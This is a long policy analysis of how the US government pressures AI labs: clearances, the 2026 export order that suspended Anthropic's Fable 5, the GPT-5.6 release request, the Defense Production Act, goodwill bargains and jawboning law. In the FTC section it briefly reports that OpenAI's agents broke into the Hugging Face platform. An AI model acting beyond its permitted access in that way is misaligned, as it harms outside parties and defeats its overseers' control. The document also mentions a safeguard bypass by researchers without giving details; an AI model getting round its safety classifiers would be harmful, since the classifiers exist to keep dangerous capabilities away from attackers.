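No frontier lab or lab employee is publicly known to have lost a security clearance. This is only weak evidence that officials have never used revocation as leverage over a lab, because individual clearance decisions are usually private and an engineer who lost a clearance would have little reason to announce it.

The Pentagon also had a practical reason to leave Anthropic's clearances in place in March. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and might have needed the company's cleared staff during that time. That reason weakens as the Pentagon moves to other suppliers. The designation could also lead Anthropic to lose its clearances gradually, even if the government never revokes them, because a company and its employees need continuing classified work to justify them. Classified work for other agencies could still justify them.

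Foreign staff make a lab more vulnerable. They normally cannot hold clearances, so a lab that employs many of them has fewer people who could replace an engineer whose clearance is suspended. Officials can also treat their presence as a risk in itself, as the government did in its case against Anthropic. Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy answered that the company's personnel go through the government's clearance vetting, according to AIChief's *pentagon anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*. This is a good answer for people who work on classified systems, but it does not cover foreign researchers who help train a model before it reaches those systems, and they could be the government's main concern.

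xAI may have the most at stake because SpaceX launches satellites for the military and intelligence agencies. In a dispute over xAI's models, officials could act against SpaceX's facility clearance or the clearance of a manager the two companies share. Because they need the launches, they would be more likely to pick out a few individuals than to act against the whole company.

A lab with little classified work and no major foreign investors could ignore most of these threats. It would lose some briefings and perhaps a future market, but its commercial products would be unaffected, since no one needs a clearance to train a model or sell it to the public. Clearances therefore give the government more influence over whom a lab employs, who invests in it and how it serves classified customers than over when it releases a commercial model.

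## Powers over model release: export controls, requested delays and the Defense Production Act

Export licences give the government more direct power over the release of a commercial model, because a lab may need one if it has foreign customers. In June 2026 a Commerce Department order applied that requirement to Anthropic, and two of the company's newest models went offline for 18 days. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI held back most of a launch at officials' request.

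### The Fable 5 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

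Amazon researchers soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that, according to an administration official, the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

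At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but not permanent residents. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

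The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. A lab that already knew its users' nationality would lose less from such an order, but it would have to collect proof of citizenship or residence from every user.

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, negotiated with Lutnick over the next two weeks. Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

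The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because officials could check each organisation that would use it. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government had good reason to take the report seriously. In April, Anthropic itself had judged an earlier Mythos model too risky to distribute widely because it was very good at finding weaknesses in software. The company could offer Fable 5 to the public only because of the model's safeguards. If those failed, criminals or foreign spies might get a powerful hacking tool, and switching the model off later would not undo any attacks they had already carried out.

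David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes him describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

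Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known weaknesses. It argued that no lab can yet make safeguards perfect, so recalling every model that had one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

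The company later tested the findings on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same weaknesses, and every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. The company also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong.

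This evidence is more specific than anything the government has published, although it comes from the company with the most to gain from it. It also does not address officials' possible fear that a person who could get around the safeguards for a minor task would manage it for a dangerous one.

The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused a fix. They may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic may have declined to withdraw a popular product over a finding it considered trivial, and officials may have taken that as a refusal to deal with the problem.

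An administration official also gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. No fix to Fable 5 could have addressed that concern, which would apply equally to any model with the same abilities.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier and Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But within two weeks officials asked OpenAI to restrict a model they considered similar to Mythos. That request makes it less likely that retaliation was the only motive, though hostility could still have made officials quicker to use an order against Anthropic.

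### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted this inconvenience to its customers while maintaining that the bypass had exposed no dangerous ability, which suggests that the order changed the model's safeguards as well as its release date.

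The company also made commitments about future models:

- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its own staff.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set aside teams and computing power for joint research.
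- It will work with the government and other labs on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing.

In his 30 June letter, Lutnick described an agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. None of the published commitments gives Commerce a veto over Anthropic's next release.

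The early access was probably a small concession for Anthropic, because it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. Anthropic objected to how Commerce used its power in June, but it supports giving the government a statutory power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

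Other labs can learn little from the settlement. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the two sides settled through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered the order or what would satisfy the government. It warns that companies may disclose fewer weaknesses if disclosure can lead to a recall.

### "Is informed" letters and the legal dispute

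Commerce normally controls exports through published rules that apply to every company. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters dealt with specific buyers, whereas the one sent to Anthropic covered foreign nationals everywhere.

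Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, section 744.22(b), allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

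The regulation fits the government's worry about foreign spies but not the breadth of the order, which also covered people with no apparent link to spying, such as a Canadian accountant. Commerce could answer that spies conceal their location, so they could easily evade a ban limited to a few countries. Mayer Brown nevertheless found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

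#### Is access to a model an export?

When a customer uses Fable 5, the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. The customer sends and receives text but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Commerce therefore has to show that letting someone use the model counts as exporting it.

US export rules treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. But the company has to "release" the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this has traditionally meant handing over something like source code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if they transferred no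 technology or source code.

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law. Its supporters evidently thought that the Commerce Department lacked the power to regulate such access, or at least needed clearer authority.

Commerce could argue that access lets a foreign lab copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse-engineering ordinary software. People can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

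Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. That would support a ban on giving foreigners those answers. To justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably prevent such answers.

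The order had its strongest legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. But as Rozenshtein noted, those employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem. A lasting control on weights could also badly hurt a lab without affecting its customers, because it would make it very hard for US labs to hire foreign researchers.

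Under the existing rules, the case against treating ordinary access as an export looks stronger than the case for it. But Commerce can revise its regulations, and it would probably have a better chance in court if it did so openly before issuing another order.

#### Can the government regulate one company by letter?

The regulations expressly allow letters to individual companies, so addressing only Anthropic was not unlawful in itself. It is harder to tell whether Commerce skipped steps the statute requires. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether other labs' models had the same ability and whether Commerce had tested them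 against the same standard.

Kessler told Congress in July that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said Commerce does not need their formal approval to send "is informed" letters. Lutnick could therefore act within hours, without needing any other department to agree that the danger justified an order.

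Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a temporary control based on the technical abilities that worry it, and apply it to every model that has them. This would be fairer because labs would know in advance when they needed a licence, and officials would have to restrict a favoured company's model on the same terms as a disfavoured one's.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to make such broad arguments. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which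 may have left the court with nothing to decide.

Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. In March it had needed 17 days to win an injunction against the Pentagon. At that pace, a suit filed on 12 June would have produced an injunction on 29 June, one day before Commerce lifted the controls. A company has little reason to risk losing in court when it can settle just as quickly.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

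According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved, the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI never received a public order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. A person familiar with the talks said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

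OpenAI began a limited preview two days later. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The company described the arrangement as voluntary and wrote that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks (OpenAI).

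Altman wrote that extensive safety tests were "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", CNA reported. Officials who approve a model's customers, rather than just test the model, can give one business a head start over a competitor. If the government approves one bank and not another, only the approved bank can use the new model to check its software for weaknesses. Without published criteria or a way to appeal, the other bank can do little except wait.

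The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). Altman said the company had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with officials (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). The request therefore affected more than the release date, although OpenAI might have made some of those changes anyway.

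The delay may also have cost OpenAI less than 13 days of sales, because the company might have wanted some of that time for testing even without a request. When it announced the preview, it said that people would spend two more weeks testing the model's defences before the general launch.

### Testing before release

Before the June order, the government relied on labs to submit their models voluntarily. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Rasser, and has carried out more than 40 evaluations. These agreements give the government early information about a model's abilities but do not by themselves entitle officials to stop its release.

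President Trump built on this system in an executive order on 2 June. He told agencies to develop classified tests and a process through which labs could share a model up to 30 days before launch. The government and the lab could then choose trusted partners for early access. The order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. Sacks had sought this limit because he feared that the biggest labs would use licensing to their own advantage.

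A lab that refuses to take part therefore breaks no law and faces no fixed penalty. But less than three weeks after Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A lab that refuses now has to consider the possibility of an export order.

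According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, some AI executives had reportedly already concluded that the government expected early access and regular consultation before major launches. If they are right, labs now find it hard to decline an invitation to share a model, even when nobody mentions a penalty.

CAISI's size limits what the government can do with this access. According to Rasser, it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. An agency that small needs the labs' help to test their models, and Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power makes the tests more practical but less independent. If CAISI cannot finish its tests quickly, officials may have to choose between approving a model they have barely tested and asking for a delay.

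The government can also test models whose release it cannot control. On 23 July, CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be published. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 test tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

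That gap gives Washington a reason to worry most about American models. If the gap closes, holding back an American lab's release will improve security less, because attackers could download a comparable model from China.

### The Defense Production Act

Export controls can keep a model from customers, but they cannot make a lab supply one. Hegseth's threat in February to invoke the Defense Production Act suggested that the government might try to compel supply. Three of the act's titles are relevant, and they give the government quite different powers.

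| Part of the act | What the government can do | What it could mean for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Require a company to accept defense orders and fill them before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities | An order to supply Claude or computing capacity to the Pentagon |
| Title III | Offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments | Money to expand production, which a lab could turn down |
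| Title VII | Demand information and reports from industry | Compulsory disclosure of tests or computing capacity |

The Pentagon could have forced Anthropic to provide Claude only under Title I of the Defense Production Act. It would have had a plausible case for an order covering a version that Anthropic already sold. Wilfully refusing such an order carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab, but also up to a year in prison.

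Anthropic, however, was willing to supply Claude. The dispute was about its two restrictions, and it is unclear whether the act can force a supplier to give up its usual conditions as well as accept an order. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the phrase covers only commercial matters such as price and delivery. The rules also let Commerce direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

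The government would have had more difficulty defending an order to retrain Claude. The same rules normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a Claude trained to accept tasks it currently refuses might count as a new product. Anthropic could also have argued that forcing it to change how its model answers violated its freedom of speech, although courts have not settled how far that freedom covers training a model. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could not have used it to make engineers stay and do the work.

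Amodei said at the time that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The two positions are partly compatible, since the military can depend on a product and distrust its supplier. But defending both in court would have been awkward for the government, and it went ahead only with the designation.

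Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said that even threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act could have a chilling effect on the whole industry, according to *Anthropic vs. the Pentagon*.

The power to demand information has a clearer precedent. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters to the government. Trump cancelled that requirement on his first day back in office. A future president could try to revive it to get information about models long before their release, without having to show that access to a model is an export or that a lab must retrain one.

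### What the June order did to later requests

Before 12 June, a lab's lawyers could have pointed out that no one had ever used export controls to close access to a model. When officials approached OpenAI in late June, Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks, so they did not need to explain what an order could do. In the earlier model of when a lab gives in, this raises p, the lab's estimate of how likely the government is to carry out a threat.

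The two episodes give a rough idea of how large p would have to be. Suppose a lab loses the same amount for every day without its newest model. Accepting a 13-day preview is then better than risking an 18-day shutdown if the lab thinks refusal is more than 72 per cent likely to bring an order (13 divided by 18). A lab probably loses more per day from a shutdown than from a delayed launch, because customers have already built the model into their products. If it loses twice as much, the threshold falls to 36 per cent.

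OpenAI's public explanation fits this reasoning. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which implies it expected that refusing would keep the model unavailable for longer. But a source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown. OpenAI may also have shared some of the government's security concerns, or wanted to protect its wider relationship with officials. The order against Anthropic cannot explain why OpenAI started talking to the government, but it probably made OpenAI more willing to limit the preview to approved customers, a condition it openly disliked.

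Repeating the order would hurt the government too, because it could drive more foreign customers away from American models. A request to delay a release avoids much of that harm, because customers don't lose a model they already have.

The threat of an order still gives the government leverage, even though the order's legality is uncertain. A lab that refused a request and then received an order might eventually win in court, but it would lose sales until a judge intervened, and competitors could launch their own models in the meantime. Commerce can also still threaten other labs, because it withdrew the June order a week after Legion sued, before a court had settled whether access to a model is an export.

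## Regulatory goodwill as an unwritten bargain

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers in June, although no law required it to and no public document promised it anything in return. But the company would need the same administration's help with later models, data centres and visas. Regulatory goodwill means officials using their discretion in a company's favour, which the company hopes to earn or keep by cooperating. Neither side can sue the other for breaking such a bargain, so each has to keep giving the other a reason to continue.

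Economists call an unenforceable exchange of this kind a relational contract. Suppose that each year a lab makes concessions that cost it c and receives favours worth v. If it stops cooperating, it saves c immediately, but officials withdraw the favours from the following year. Let r be the chance that the arrangement survives from one year to the next, since officials leave office or change their minds. Ignoring interest, a lab that keeps cooperating can expect to gain (v − c)(1 + r + r² + …), or (v − c)/(1 − r), while a lab that stops gets v once. Cooperating therefore pays when

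c ≤ r × v

If the favours are worth $100 million a year and r is 90 per cent, the lab should be willing to make concessions worth up to $90 million a year. If an approaching election cuts r to 50 per cent, the limit falls to $50 million. Officials have to make a similar calculation about what the lab will still do for them next year.

A lost favour is also harder to notice than a punishment. If a permit takes eight months instead of three, the lab may never learn whether anyone intended the delay.

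### What officials can grant or withhold

Most labs want relief from state AI laws because a company that sells nationwide has to follow many sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws his administration considered burdensome.

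The Justice Department announced that task force on 9 January 2026. It has since folded it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force that also coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The labs therefore have to deal with the same unit about lawsuits they want and prosecutions they fear. They also still need help from judges or Congress, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so they have a continuing reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

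Data centres need permits and electricity. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to speed up federal permits for data-centre projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Four cabinet secretaries can select other projects for the same treatment, so they can grant it as a favour. Federal goodwill is of limited help, because state and local authorities control zoning and many decisions about power, and many communities oppose the construction.

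Labs that build abroad also need export licences for chips. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42. Six months later, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Officials could have taken longer or attached different conditions, and OpenAI could have done little about it.

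The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has wide discretion over whom it investigates and for how long. On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed an industry-wide probe into the dangers AI poses to consumers, as Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reported that the commission planned to demand information and executives' testimony, and to examine METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

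FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson began the probe before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The commission did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Even without a violation, an open investigation takes up executives' time and gives a lab a reason to avoid annoying the chairman.

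In 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. Those companies provide much of Anthropic's computing power, so an order to unwind a partnership could hurt it more than a fine would.

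Visas give officials influence over individual researchers. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 people to work for Anthropic on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions. He let the homeland security secretary exempt a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, another favour that officials can grant selectively.

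A federal judge later blocked the fee, Rahman reported, but the White House has announced an extension to September 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Paying the fee for all 219 people would have cost $21.9 million, which hardly matters to Anthropic. Losing a few researchers it cannot easily replace would be worse. The administration has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a programme that many foreign workers need for a green card.

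### What the labs have given

Google, Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Later that year, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump. Google also paid $22 million towards the new White House ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his YouTube account.

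None of this proves an exchange. Brockman gave his own money, and people often donate to politicians they agree with. But a company has little business reason to fund a ballroom except to please the person who wants it.

Public support is an even smaller concession. Altman stood beside Trump at the White House in January 2025 to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and credited him with making it possible. After Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Elon Musk backed rebranding his own AI business to match, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The new term has no more commercial value than the old one, so adopting it mainly signals loyalty.

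Labs may regret such gestures if power changes hands. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an openly hostile article, predicted that after the November midterm elections, new Democratic majorities would investigate the companies' dealings with Trump. That prospect lowers r and adds a future risk to cooperating now.

Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

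### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The labs made their most formal voluntary commitment on 29 September 2026, when six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

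On a single page, the companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator.
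- An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole process.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government cannot enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord also did not create a common auditor or testing method. Each lab can choose its own evaluator, so one could meet the terms with a much easier audit than another.

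The promises may still have some legal force. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often treated broken public promises as deception, particularly promises about privacy. If a lab falsely told customers that an outside auditor checked its controls, the FTC could bring a case. The FTC is already investigating the labs, and it can now check their conduct against their promises.

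On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other leaders include Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

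This membership makes it easier for officials to link one issue to another. A lab that disappoints Clayton over the accord also disappoints a body whose leaders include the head of the FTC and the official who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A lab can take these officials' other powers into account even if no one mentions them.

The Force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline. It told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning is strong for a voluntary system, though the accord itself provides no penalty.

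Officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
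| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to monitor. Outsiders can find out whether a lab has hired an auditor, but they lack the access to judge how thorough the audit is. The dates also give the companies a reason to return to the White House and give officials a regular chance to ask for more.

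### From goodwill to ownership

Some companies have given the government a financial claim as well as cooperation. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his past investments in China. They met a few days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10 per cent of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants the government had already awarded Intel. Tan kept his job, and the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board in most cases.

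That same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25 per cent share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for licence applications, so a rival or a member of the public might think these payments illegal. The companies did not want to challenge the arrangement because it let them sell the chips.

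Kalash (2026) writes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI reportedly discussed a similar idea, giving the government a 5 per cent stake so that citizens could share in the gains from AI. Kalash suggests that a small stake could be cheaper for a lab than punitive regulation or an antitrust case, and warns that it could let the lab buy political indulgence.

A stake would last longer than goodwill because an official who changes his mind cannot simply cancel it. It would also raise k, the government's cost of punishing the lab. If the government owned 5 per cent of a lab worth $1 trillion, a sanction that cut the lab's value by a tenth would cost the public $5 billion. Rivals that had given no stake would lack this protection, so the first lab to offer one might pressure the others to follow.

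Kalash would reduce this conflict of interest by putting any stake in a separate public fund with limited or no voting rights, and by giving the lab no immunity from antitrust, liability or safety rules. The fund would share in the profits but could not tell the lab what to build. This would limit the state's influence through ownership, but the government would keep its other powers over the lab.

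Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, considers the more extreme possibility that the government seizes a lab. The government can take private property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. In his simplest example, a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, so the government pays $200 million and controls it. He argues that the government might get Anthropic for much less than the $1.4 trillion the company hoped to be worth when it sold shares.

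Anthropic's share structure suggests one way this could happen. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company that Anthropic's founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. Shares held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, elect a majority of the board and also carry no right to profits. A government that seized both the founders' share and the Trust's shares would control Anthropic without buying investors' shares. The owners would argue that control of a trillion-dollar company is very valuable, and a court would have few comparable sales to help it set a value.

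A forced takeover of a lab would probably need authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without it. A takeover also would not stop researchers from leaving. A lab therefore has more reason to expect a request for a small stake than a takeover.

### The law of jawboning

Officials are free to praise, criticise or try to persuade a company. Jawboning is the practice of informally pressuring a private party with an open or implied threat, and it can violate the First Amendment when officials use it to suppress speech.

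The leading case is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

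In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that an official may not coerce a private party into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf, and that calling the offer an inducement rather than a threat made no difference.

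This ruling treats selective leniency as a possible form of coercion, so an FTC official who offered to drop an investigation if a lab stopped campaigning for state AI laws would be in serious legal trouble. But a lab that won the legal argument might still receive no damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the association's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

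Murthy v. Missouri (2024) shows how hard it is to bring such a case. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they could not sue for an order stopping the officials, because they had not shown that a particular official's pressure caused a particular platform to restrict their posts. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun to do so before much of the pressure.

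Anyone outside a lab who objected to a quiet bargain would face the same obstacle. Suppose a lab dropped its public support for a state safety law after a meeting at the White House. A group that had counted on that support would have to show that the officials caused the change, and the lab could say it had changed its mind. The people who know what happened in the meeting have the least reason to sue, since the lab wants favours from the government and the officials want the lab's cooperation.

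The First Amendment protects a lab's advocacy, but it less clearly protects a decision to delay a model or hire an auditor. A lab that sued would also have to show that officials had made a threat, and an official who simply takes longer over a licence makes no statement that the lab could use as evidence.

Bribery law does little to stop officials from trading favors for donations. In McCormick v. United States (1991), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who treat a campaign contribution as extortion must prove that the official explicitly promised something in return. A donor and an official who both understand the exchange but never state it are usually safe from conviction.

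### A bargain or shared interests?

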